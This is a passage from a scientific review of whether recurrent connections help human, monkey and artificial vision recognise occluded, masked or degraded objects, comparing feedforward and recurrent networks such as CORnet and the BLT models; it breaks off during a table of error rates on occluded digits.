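People can recognise an object from a small part of it. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) took 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles and hid all but the parts visible through small, randomly placed windows. Twenty-one people saw each picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds and picked one of the five categories. They were right 80% of the time with 35% of the object visible, and 59% of the time with 10% visible. Guessing would give 20%.

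The human brain probably needs longer to recognize an object when only fragments of it are visible. Tang and colleagues used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy who had seen pictures of this kind. Activity in the ventral stream still differed between object categories when only fragments were visible, but the difference appeared later, and the delay depended on which fragments showed. At one electrode, the response to the same object peaked at 206 ms with one set of fragments and at 248 ms with another. Kang and colleagues reviewed such studies and put the usual delay for occluded objects at 50 to 100 ms.

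Because covering parts of a picture differs from deleting them, *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019) used pictures of camels, deer, cars and motorcycles behind black circles. Fifteen people saw each picture for 34 ms while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields of their brains with millisecond precision. The circles covered 0%, 60% or 80% of the object, and the 0% pictures still contained circles, placed where they didn't cover it. For every millisecond, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two of the objects using the MEG signals.

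Both teams decided in advance what would make an image hard. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (Kar et al., 2019) defined hard images by comparing monkeys with an artificial network, AlexNet. Two monkeys saw 1,320 images for 100 ms each and chose which of two objects each image had contained. The researchers scored the monkeys and AlexNet by d′, which measures how well an observer distinguishes two alternatives and is 0 for guessing. They found 266 "challenge" images on which the monkeys' d′ exceeded AlexNet's by at least 1.5, and 149 control images on which the two did about equally well. They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex and determined when a linear readout of that activity first matched the monkeys' accuracy.

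| Measurement | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| MEG signals first separate the objects (Rajaei and colleagues) | 79 ms | 123 ms (60% covered) |
| MEG signals separate them best (Rajaei and colleagues) | 139 ms | 199 ms (60% covered) |
| IT readout matches the monkeys (Kar) | 115 ms | 145 ms (challenge images) |

Rajaei and colleagues counted the objects as separable once the classifier had been significantly better than chance for ten milliseconds. A weaker signal reaches that threshold later even if it starts at the same moment, so it can be mistaken for a delayed one. To check for this, they trained the classifier on uncovered objects and tested it on covered ones, and the reverse. The results looked somewhat more like a difference in speed than in strength, with 63% and 66% of the significant time points falling on the side that a delay would predict.

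The monkey recordings deal with this problem better. IT neurons started responding to challenge and control images at practically the same time (the difference was 0.17 ms), and around 150 ms they fired about 17% more strongly to the challenge images. But the activity from which a simple readout could identify the object came later for the challenge images. The lag was still about 24 ms after the researchers equalised the low-level properties of the two sets, 28 ms when the monkeys looked at the images without doing a task, and 34 ms in monkeys that had never learned the task.

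Occlusion, object size and several other properties only weakly predicted which images took longest. The gap between AlexNet and the monkeys was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.44. Testing recurrence only on occluded objects may therefore miss many of the images on which the brain does extra processing.

### Cutting the processing short

Backward masking tests whether the brain needs the extra time, which a delay alone doesn't show. Experimenters show a noise pattern, the mask, straight after the image. By the time activity from the mask enters the visual hierarchy, the first sweep of activity from the image is already on its way up. Signals that loop back to the lower areas reach them when they are already responding to the mask, so masking should mostly disrupt recurrent processing.

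The results fit this reasoning. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, masking lowered accuracy on whole objects only at the shortest interval, but severely lowered accuracy on fragments at intervals up to 100 ms. Rajaei and colleagues started their mask 51 ms after the image. It had no significant effect on uncovered objects, but for covered objects it removed the late peak in the MEG signals and reduced naming accuracy. In Kar's monkeys, the mask produced a d′ gap of 0.81 between control and challenge images when the image lasted 67 ms, but the gap disappeared when it lasted 267 ms.

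Tang and colleagues also linked the two kinds of evidence image by image. They took 650 of the fragmented pictures that the patients had seen and measured how badly masking affected each one in 33 other people. Pictures that had produced later responses in the patients were also more vulnerable to masking, with a correlation of 0.37. This correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation, which is reasonable given that the timings came from single trials and the masking scores from different people. But it held only at two chosen electrodes, and only for the category each electrode responded to most.

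Masking has several weaknesses as evidence for recurrent processing. One is that a mask could impair recognition of easy and hard images equally and still seem to affect only the hard ones. Suppose a mask halves sensitivity (d′) for every image, and an unbiased observer has to say which of two objects was shown.

| Image | d′ without mask | Accuracy | d′ with mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
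| Whole object | 8 | almost 100% | 4 | 98% |
| Fragment | 2 | 84% | 1 | 69% |

Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points for the fragment but only about two for the whole object. People in Tang's experiment were near the ceiling on whole objects, which may explain part of the difference. A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation of the monkey results, because Kar and colleagues chose control images on which the monkeys performed about as well as on the challenge images.

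A mask also limits how long a system can gather evidence from an image. Any system that gathers evidence gradually will do worse on difficult images when it has less time, even if it has no recurrent connections. Rajaei and colleagues also mention an older, purely feedforward account, in which the mask travels through a fast channel and interferes with the image as it passes through a slower one. They reject this account because masking did not impair recognition of unoccluded objects. But the same interference may make a hard object unrecognisable while leaving an easy one recognisable.

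Even if masking disrupts recurrent loops, it can't show which ones. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a masking study in humans, counts both lateral connections and long-range feedback as recurrence. It also notes that feedforward and recurrent activity overlap in space and time soon after the first feedforward sweep, so a mask can't be timed to remove one without affecting the other.

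### The models that matched the brain

All three teams compared their results with artificial networks. Tang and colleagues trained a classifier on AlexNet's responses to whole objects and tested it on fragments. The classifier did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible, as did classifiers based on several newer networks, including ResNet-50. The team then connected the 4,096 units near the top of AlexNet to one another, with weights that made the response to each whole object an attractor, a stable state that nearby states move toward. The network started in a state set by the image and updated until it settled.

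With these lateral connections, accuracy on fragments rose significantly, to 57%. The model also reproduced the effect of masking: accuracy was 37% when the mask arrived after two steps and 58% when it arrived after 256. Like the hand-built attractor model from 2014, it may only have been recalling stored objects. But further training on the same 325 whole objects did not help AlexNet with fragments, so having seen the objects is not enough. People also managed the task with novel shapes they had never seen in fragments. Tang and colleagues accept that an unrolled version of their model could do what the recurrent version does.

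The recurrent model of Rajaei and colleagues is even closer to a feedforward one. They took a 152-layer ResNet and redrew it as a five-layer network, treating the ResNet's successive blocks as repeated steps within each layer. It reached human accuracy after 13 steps for objects 60% covered and after 43 steps for objects 80% covered. Unlike AlexNet, it also matched the MEG signals for covered objects. But it performs the same computation as the original ResNet. Rajaei and colleagues say themselves that performance depends on the number of nonlinear operations, which can come from layers or iterations. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that depth helps with occlusion, but hardly any evidence that recurrence does.

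Kar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the monkey recordings. AlexNet's top layer predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT activity between 90 and 110 ms after the image appeared, but less than 20% later on, when the objects in many challenge images could first be decoded from IT. Much deeper feedforward networks predicted this late activity 5.8 percentage points better than AlexNet and other eight-layer networks. CORnet, a four-layer network with lateral connections, also predicted it better than the eight-layer networks. The images that the deeper networks still got wrong were ones that took even longer to decode from IT.

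The brain has few visual areas but many loops, so it plausibly gets its extra transformations by passing signals through the loops repeatedly. These experiments give reason to expect that extra processing helps with hard images, but they do not show that adding loops to an artificial network would help, or that loops would help more than the same amount of extra depth.

### Which loops the brain uses

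A signal takes roughly 10 to 15 ms to pass from one stage of the ventral stream to the next, so the monkeys' 30 ms delay is long enough for at least two more stages. Kar and colleagues list several routes consistent with this delay: back to V4, V2 or V1, to the prefrontal cortex, through structures beneath the cortex, or around a circuit within IT.

Rajaei and colleagues favour local loops over long-range feedback. Between 110 and 200 ms, the sensors that best distinguished covered objects stayed in roughly the same place, and a classifier trained at one moment near the peak also worked at neighbouring moments, which suggests that the activity was sustained. They also cite studies in which long-range feedback to IT becomes prominent only after 200 ms. However, MEG locates activity too coarsely to rule out exchange between neighbouring areas, and Rajaei and colleagues allow that feedback may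 play a larger role when objects appear against natural backgrounds.

Early visual cortex provides direct evidence for both top-down feedback and local recurrence. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review of how the brain fills in the hidden parts of objects, describes recordings in which V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 ms before V1 neurons did. A feedforward signal would reach V1 first, so the natural explanation is feedback from V2. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes an experiment in mice that used light to stimulate V1 neurons encoding illusory contours, which are edges an animal perceives where the image has none. The stimulation set off the rest of the corresponding activity pattern within V1, with no image on the screen. Local connections can therefore complete a pattern by themselves, at least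 in mice and for simple contours.

In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested whether a recurrent loop matters by switching off part of it. They used a drug to silence parts of that prefrontal region in monkeys while recording from the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Object information in IT became worse, mainly from about 150 ms after the image appeared, and the monkeys made more mistakes on images for which this information normally emerges late. Both their behaviour and their IT activity became more like those of feedforward models.

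This is much stronger evidence than masking provides, because the image stays the same and the drug does not act on the ventral stream directly. It shows that IT depends on input from outside the ventral stream to reach its usual accuracy, but not what that input carries. Prefrontal cortex might send back a signal about what the object probably is, or it might provide a more general boost, such as attention, that helps more with hard images than with easy ones. *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout* (Wehrheim and Kar, 2026), a conference presentation, argues that the region refines IT's representations of harder images rather than merely reading them out.

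If the prefrontal result is right, one of the most important loops for hard images has no counterpart in the B, BL, BT and BLT networks. The top-down feedback in those networks comes from a higher layer of the same visual hierarchy, so the result only indirectly supports adding it.

### Feedback that corrects a first impression

In most masking experiments, people do worse when they have less time, but a weak signal could also explain this. Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, used an illusion to avoid this problem. When one dot in a tilted pair is black and the other is white, people who see the pair in their peripheral vision tend to perceive it as tilted at right angles to its true direction. Many V1 neurons respond to light in one strip of the image and to darkness in the strip beside it. The two dots can fall into the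 two strips of a neuron that prefers the perpendicular direction, which makes its response misleading.

Zhaoping's theory is that only a small part of the information in V1 reaches later areas. These areas form a first guess from it, then use feedback to V1 to check the guess against information that did not get through the first time. The feedback goes mainly to the centre of the visual field, so people normally see the illusion only at the edges. The theory predicts that blocking the feedback should make the illusion appear in the centre too.

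Fifteen observers looked at patterns of up to 144 dot pairs for 10 to 100 ms, followed by a mask, and reported whether most pairs tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. With pairs of a single colour, they were right about 60% of the time at 10 ms. With black-and-white pairs, their accuracy at 10 ms was significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, but at 100 ms it was nearly perfect. If the mask had only weakened the signal, accuracy would have fallen towards 50% but not below it, so the early signal must have indicated the wrong tilt and later processing must have corrected it.

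To separate the two influences, Zhaoping modelled accuracy as

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[S_{\text{ff}}(t)+S_{\text{fb}}(t)]}}$$

where $S_{\text{ff}}$ is the feedforward evidence available after viewing time $t$ and $S_{\text{fb}}$ is the evidence from feedback. For black-and-white pairs, the best fit has feedforward evidence that levels off at −0.48 within a few tens of milliseconds, and feedback evidence that grows more slowly towards +5.97. The fitted formula gives an accuracy of about 45% at 10 ms, 55% at 30 ms and 98% at 100 ms. Zhaoping concludes that feedback dominates what people see in central vision after only about 20 ms of viewing.

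The experiment shows that perception has at least two stages, and that the second can reverse the first. Calling the second stage feedback is an interpretation, because the formula doesn't specify which way the signals travel. A slower feedforward pathway carrying better information could also start late and reverse the first impression. Zhaoping did fit a model with feedforward evidence alone, and it fit about four times worse by the usual measure, but the evidence in that model could never change sign, so the model could not have produced the illusion. The case for feedback in particular rests more on the fact that the illusion is normally absent from central vision, and on tracing studies in marmosets that found much denser feedback to the part of V1 that represents the centre of the visual field.

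Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, approached feedback from the modelling side. They trained a generative network on patches of natural images, without any labels. It has a lower level $z_1$, which stands for V1, and a higher level $z_2$, which stands for V2 and comes to represent textures. The network infers the lower-level features as

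$$p(z_1 \mid \text{image}) = \int p(z_1 \mid z_2, \text{image})\,p(z_2 \mid \text{image})\,dz_2$$

The model estimates the texture from the image, then uses that estimate as context for inferring the edges. As in the Rao–Ballard model, context matters most when the image is noisy or partly hidden. The model predicts the known sensitivity of V2 neurons to texture. It also accounts for top-down effects on the average responses of V1 neurons and on how the responses of pairs of these neurons vary together when the same image is repeated.

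The same probabilities can also be factored from the bottom up, from the image to $z_1$ and from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The two versions are equivalent if inference is exact, but a real network has to approximate it, and the approximations can behave differently. Csikor and colleagues thus give a reason why the direction of the connections could matter. But their evidence is the resemblance between a model and neural recordings, so it can't show how removing the feedback would affect perception.

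### Adversarial images shown to people

If later processing protects people from adversarial images, people should be easier to fool when they see the images only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. They computed perturbations that misled a group of artificial networks, then showed the altered pictures to people for about 60 to 70 ms, followed by a mask. The perturbations pushed people's choices towards the attack's target category. The same perturbations had much less effect when they were flipped upside down before being added to the pictures, so general loss of image quality doesn't explain the result.

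These perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, eight times the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet. People's vulnerability under time pressure fits the idea that recurrent processing normally corrects such errors. But the experiment relies on brief viewing and masking, so the same doubts apply. People with little time have less evidence of every kind and may rely more on whatever the perturbation provides.

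*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial perturbations influence people even without such tight time limits. People saw two versions of the same picture, perturbed towards different categories, and had to choose, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither looked like one. They chose the version perturbed to make networks classify it as a cat more often than chance, even when pixel values changed by only two levels out of 255. Extra time evidently doesn't remove the influence entirely. But a slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking a vase for a cat, so the finding doesn't mean that people are as fragile as networks.

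Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so both teams had to make their images against artificial networks and hope that the effect would carry over to people. Neither experiment therefore measures human robustness the way researchers measure it in networks. People might be much easier to fool with perturbations made specifically for them. Until someone can make such perturbations, the apparent gap between people and networks partly reflects a difference in attack strength.

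## Comparing brain-modelled networks with standard ones and with people

If loops help people recognise difficult images, an artificial network modelled on the ventral stream might cope with them better than a standard network, and might also make the same mistakes as people. The best-known networks of this kind are the CORnet family, which James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT developed.

### The CORnet family

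*CORnet* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018) describes networks with four areas named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a linear readout. Standard deep networks have many more layers than the ventral stream has areas, so researchers usually search for the layer that best predicts each brain area. CORnet fixes the pairing in advance, so the pairing can turn out to be wrong. It was slightly wrong in the two simpler versions, where the model's V2 area predicted neurons in the real V4 a little better than its V4 area did.

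CORnet-Z ("Zero") is purely feedforward, with one convolution per area. It classified 48% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 58% for AlexNet. CORnet-R ("Recurrent") adds lateral connections within each area, and signals advance by one area per time step. The DiCarlo Lab later found that its released code did not follow this timing and issued a corrected version, CORnet-RT, but saw no major differences between the two.

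CORnet-S ("Skip") is the most accurate version. Its V1 is feedforward. Each of the other areas applies a series of convolutions, then takes its own output as its next input. V2 and IT process the signal twice, and V4 four times. As in a ResNet, a skip connection adds the input of the convolutions to their output.

Each loop in CORnet-S stays within a single area, so the network has no top-down feedback. Unlike in the BL networks, an area's first output replaces its original input, and the next area receives only the final result. CORnet-S is therefore very similar to a ResNet in which neighbouring blocks share weights.

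*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) gives CORnet-S a depth of 15, counting each layer once. Because most of the layers repeat, its computational depth is about 30. It reached 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet, better than the other networks of similar depth by the first count.

### What a match to neural data measures

The laboratory compared CORnet-S with other networks on Brain-Score, a set of tests of how closely a network resembles the primate visual system. In 2019, the overall score was the average of four tests. Two measured how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V4 and IT. The third compared the network's pattern of errors on individual images with people's. The fourth used Kar's recordings to test whether the images that took longest to decode from monkey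 IT also took longest to decode from the network.

CORnet-S had the highest score, 0.471. The feedforward network PNASNet came thirteenth, although it was much more accurate on ImageNet (82.9%). But the timing test accounts for part of CORnet-S's lead. CORnet-S scored 0.25 on it, while feedforward networks automatically scored zero because their responses don't change over time. A feedforward network that equalled CORnet-S on the other three tests would have scored 0.41 overall. Kubilius and colleagues say only that CORnet-S is one of the top models when the timing test is excluded.

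In experiments that changed one feature of CORnet-S at a time, having at least a few recurrent steps mattered most for Brain-Score. But removing steps also reduces depth, so these experiments can't separate the effect of recurrence from that of depth. All the variants used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

The 2018 paper acknowledges that Brain-Score was not a fully independent test either, because it guided the design of the CORnet family. The laboratory tried hundreds of architectures before settling on these. It also chose the version of CORnet-S from the point in training when its Brain-Score was highest, although its ImageNet accuracy later rose to 74.4%.

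Matching neural data is also different from being robust. None of the four tests measures how much accuracy a network loses when an image is noisy, hidden or under attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) examined whether the two are related. It scored 118 ready-made networks on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, a limit kept small so that the networks would differ in how many images they still classified correctly.

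A network's average match to neural data explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Its average match to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with robustness under the stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors, especially those measuring responses to textures in V1 and V2 or a preference for shape over texture. With 106 benchmarks, a few high correlations could arise by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when several related benchmarks show the same pattern.

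Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks with a simulated V1 at the front because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. Earlier work had reported that such networks were unusually robust. Leaving them out could therefore have weakened the correlation, but gradient masking could also have inflated the robustness reported earlier.

Making a network robust does not reliably make it more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT, and found them no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were, although they had become less similar to the ordinary networks.

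### Making the same mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still find different images hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, which is how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, beyond what chance would produce. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

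$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images.

Geirhos and colleagues compared CORnet-S, then the leading model on Brain-Score, with ten people and several feedforward networks on 1,280 images. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the shape counted as the correct answer.

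| Pair | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were each right on about 18% of the images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 70% of the images, but a κ of 0.711 means that they did so on about 91%. This is less surprising because the design of CORnet-S closely follows a ResNet. Feedforward networks with very different architectures also tended to make the same mistakes. The highest κ in the study was 0.793, between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer network of another type.

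The low agreement between networks and people is harder to interpret. People were right on about 78% of the images, so an observer who is right on 18% can agree with them on at most 40%. They would agree on 32% by chance, which limits κ with a typical person to about 0.12. The networks' low accuracy therefore explains much of the gap between 0.07 and 0.33. It doesn't affect the comparison of CORnet-S with ResNet-50, since the two were equally accurate, and CORnet-S agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did, despite its recurrent loops.

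The same study also tested robustness more directly, using photographs with increasing amounts of distortion. The accuracy of CORnet-S followed that of ResNet-50 and not that of people. Changing the training data made more difference than adding recurrent loops. Training a feedforward network on images with altered textures raised the share of its decisions based on shape from about 21% to 81%, and its κ with people from 0.066 to 0.195. Some of the increase in κ is expected, because a network that is right more often on these images can agree with people more often.

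These results are from 2020 and concern one recurrent network without top-down feedback. They show that a recurrent network can have the highest Brain-Score of its time and still respond to degraded images much like a standard feedforward network.

### Fifteen networks on sixteen kinds of difficult image

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) made a much broader comparison of 15 networks from three families. Several of the networks had top-down feedback. The paper abbreviates CORnet-Z as C, CORnet-RT as CL and CORnet-S as CS.

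| Family | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| CORnet | C, CD | CL, CS, CT, CLT, and two versions with lateral connections only in V1 or only in IT |
| B | B, BD | BL, BT, BLT |
| VGG | VGG11, VGG16 | none |

The researchers built CD and BD for the study as deeper feedforward controls. CD adds three convolutional blocks to each area of C, which gives it roughly as many parameters as CS. BD adds two blocks to each layer of B to match BLT. The VGG networks are standard feedforward designs. VGG16 has about 110 million parameters, more than twenty times as many as C.

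The pictures showed people, cats, birds, trees, fire hydrants, buildings, buses and bananas, cut out and placed on a plain grey background. This was the control condition. The 16 manipulations were chosen because earlier research had linked them to recurrent processing:

- two levels of background clutter
- four kinds of black blobs in front of the object
- four ways of deleting parts of it
- four screens with holes through which parts of it showed
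- two kinds of phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency in the image but randomises the position of its waves, for either the coarse or the fine frequencies.

The blobs, deletions and screens each removed 40% or 80% of the object, in many small pieces or a few large ones.

The researchers excluded 13 of the 231 participants for low accuracy, leaving 218. Participants saw each picture for 50 ms, followed by either a blank screen or a mask, and then chose one of the eight categories. The mask significantly reduced accuracy on the harder manipulations but not on the easier ones. Backward masking is usually thought to disrupt recurrent processing, so this result suggests that people need such processing to recognise some of the test images.

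Maniquet and colleagues trained the networks first on ImageNet and then on 32,000 unmanipulated pictures of the eight categories, whereas other researchers have fine-tuned CORnet on occluded objects. Maniquet's team repeated the second stage 20 times for each network, with different random settings, and ran the recurrent networks for five time steps.

Larger networks were more accurate, whether or not they were recurrent. The correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy was 0.69, and it was higher on the hard manipulations (0.75) than on the easy ones (0.55). The recurrent networks generally beat the small feedforward networks they were built from, but not the larger feedforward controls. Once the researchers accounted for size, recurrence had no significant effect on accuracy. VGG16 was the most accurate, about ten percentage points above the other networks on average.

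Size also predicted how closely networks matched people in which manipulations lowered accuracy most. Across the 17 conditions, the correlation between network and human accuracy was 0.77 for BD and 0.80 for CD, each the highest in its family, and 0.85 for VGG16. Across all 15 networks, the correlation between size and this match with people was 0.67. That relationship was nearly the same with a mask (0.65) and without one (0.69), whereas the recurrent networks should have matched people best without a mask if loops made networks process images more like people do.

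The confusion patterns, which record the wrong answers an observer gives, such as how often it calls a cat a bird, were evidence against recurrence. Among the nine recurrent networks, larger ones matched the human pattern less well (correlation −0.84). The six feedforward networks showed no significant trend. CS and BLT matched people worse than the simple feedforward networks in their families, while CD and VGG16 came about as close as the variability of the human data allowed.

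The researchers also looked for manipulations on which a particular kind of loop helped, but found no such pattern. Lateral connections in V1, for instance, might have helped with clutter, because animal experiments link them to separating objects from their backgrounds. The networks ranked in much the same order on nearly all the manipulations.

The accuracy result is the most relevant to robustness. It is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from the kinds of loop in these networks, but weaker evidence against a small one. Fifteen networks are a small sample, and VGG16 is an extreme case that probably strengthens the correlation with size. Parameter count also favours feedforward networks less than it might seem because, as Maniquet and colleagues point out, if size were measured in units instead, recurrence would improve accuracy without making the network bigger.

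The finding on confusions is harder to interpret. The largest recurrent networks also tend to have the most loops or the most elaborate ones, so a correlation among nine of them can't show whether size or recurrence is responsible. The human confusion pattern was also noisy, with one half of the data correlating only 0.52 with the other. The researchers read each recurrent network at a single time step, and an earlier or later one might have matched people better.

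### How far training alone can go

Differences in experience could explain much of the gap between people and standard networks. People have spent years seeing in rain, dust and poor light, while most networks learn from clear photographs. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025) tested this explanation with six feedforward networks.

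The experiment used pictures from 16 categories, hidden in random pixel noise. Visibility was measured from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clear picture, and an observer's threshold was the visibility needed for reliable recognition. Twenty people and the six networks then trained on the same 800 noisy pictures, 50 from each category, before being tested on new ones.

Before this training, the networks needed much clearer pictures than people did. Afterwards, their thresholds were slightly better than those of people before training, and not significantly different from those of people after training. A feedforward network can therefore match human robustness to this type of noise after training on fairly few examples.

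The researchers ran a second experiment to test whether the networks learned in the same way as people, which equal thresholds don't show. One group of 16 people trained only on noisy pictures of animals, and another only on noisy pictures of vehicles, furniture and other objects. Each group improved only on the kind of picture it had practised. Standard networks improved on both kinds, though more on the one they had been trained on.

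Jang and Tong suspected that people had already learned to deal with noise in general. They therefore trained the networks on moderate noise in all the categories until the networks' thresholds matched those of untrained people, and repeated the experiment. This time the networks, like people, improved only on the kind of picture they were then trained on. An analysis of one 19-layer network suggests why. When a standard network was first trained on noise, its early layers became more resistant to noise in all pictures, while its last layers improved only for the trained categories. In a network already trained on moderate noise, the early layers had less room to improve.

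These results weaken the argument that human robustness must come from recurrent connections. A single-pass network can reach the same threshold and reproduce a fairly subtle pattern of learning. But the networks were trained and tested on the same type of noise, which the ImageNet-C rules are meant to prevent, so the experiment doesn't show that they would also handle fog or occlusion. Nor does it show how people manage the task, since their brains could have learned to use recurrent connections better. The results also mean that, when networks are compared, a difference in training images can easily have a larger effect than any plausible effect of recurrence.

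### Robust networks with different categories from ours

Training can also make a network robust to adversarial attacks without making it categorise images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four adversarially trained networks, two convolutional and two transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255, the networks still classified 42% to 62% of ImageNet test images correctly.

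The researchers then searched for images to which pairs of these networks gave different labels with high confidence. They adjusted the inputs to an image generator called BigGAN until, for example, one network labelled the picture a lion and the other a race car. This gave 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

Each of the four networks matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks targeted by each image always gave opposite answers and a person's answer always matched exactly one of them. People could still have sided consistently with one network, which would then have scored well above the others, but they didn't, even on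 images where all ten participants gave the same answer.

Results from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer estimate of the gap between networks and people. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the more adversarially robust networks did not agree with people more often.

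This can happen because adversarial training covers only small changes to the training photographs. It doesn't directly train the network on images that differ more, which can include unusual pictures that people still recognise. All 21 networks were feedforward, so the study doesn't test whether recurrence would narrow the gap. But the result does mean that a recurrent network with high robust accuracy may still categorise images differently from people, and that one whose confusions differ from people's, like those in the study by Maniquet and colleagues, may still be robust.

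### What ready-made models cannot show

Ready-made networks differ in size, training images, training schedule and software as well as in their connections, so any of these could explain why a recurrent network does better than a feedforward one. Kubilius and colleagues took most of their comparison networks from three public software libraries, so they limited their claims to those particular trained networks. Reznik and colleagues likewise make no causal claims about architecture. They also had only one trained copy of each network, so they could not separate the effect of a design from chance differences between training runs.

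Maniquet and colleagues reduced these problems by training most of their networks themselves and adding the deeper controls. But the B networks still received images of 128 by 128 pixels while the others received 224 by 224, and CS came with weights from its original developers. Adjusting statistically for size can't remove differences like these, especially with only 15 networks.

Architecture still matters. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, compared more than 30 networks, changing the architecture, the training images or the training method while holding the other two constant. They tested for 15 known properties of human and monkey vision, such as confusing left–right mirror images more than upside-down ones. Architecture had the largest effect, although no network had all 15 properties. On the tests involving occlusion, convolutional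 networks did slightly better than transformers, but neither came close to people. The architectures they varied were all feedforward, so the study doesn't show how much recurrent connections matter.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks from scratch, including versions of CORnet-S. They varied the number of training images from one per category to the full dataset, then measured how well each network matched neural and behavioural data from primates. With few images, CORnet-S matched these data better than the other convolutional networks and the transformers did. Its advantage faded as the number of images grew, and the architectures came to match the data about equally well.

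This fits the theoretical argument that reusing weights restricts what a network can learn, a restriction that helps most when examples are scarce. It also suggests that the early success of CORnet-S on Brain-Score is weak evidence of how recurrent networks compare when all of them have plenty of data. But the study measured resemblance to primates rather than robustness, and CORnet-S was its only recurrent design. The researchers did not train a version without the loops, so another feature of the network could explain even the early advantage.

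## Controlled experiments on occluded objects

Comparing existing networks can't isolate the effect of recurrence because they differ in too many other ways. A cleaner test is to build recurrent and feedforward networks from the same parts, train them on the same occluded images and compare their errors. Three teams have done this, each with deeper feedforward controls than the last. The recurrent networks clearly outperformed shallow controls, but their advantage shrank as the controls got deeper.

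### Digits behind debris

Spoerer and colleagues wanted a task that was hard only because of occlusion, so their digits all had the same font, size and colour and varied only in position, which a convolutional network handles easily. In the debris task, the network had to identify one digit behind fragments of others, and in the clutter task it had to identify all of three, four or five overlapping digits. For each condition, the networks trained on 100,000 images and classified 10,000 new ones.

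The recurrent networks ran for four time steps. Two larger feedforward controls matched the recurrent networks' parameter counts more closely. B-F has 64 filters per layer instead of 32 and 38,218 parameters in total, slightly more than BLT. B-K keeps 32 filters but enlarges them from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, giving it 26,794 parameters. Spoerer's team considered B-K the fairer control because larger filters, like recurrence, give each unit more connections without adding units.

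| Error rate (%) | B | B-F | B-K | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fragments | 6.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 fragments | 40.7 | 31.2 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50 fragments | 75.6 | 68.5 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| 3 digits | 9.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 digits | 16.0 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 5 digits | 19.6 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 11.5 |

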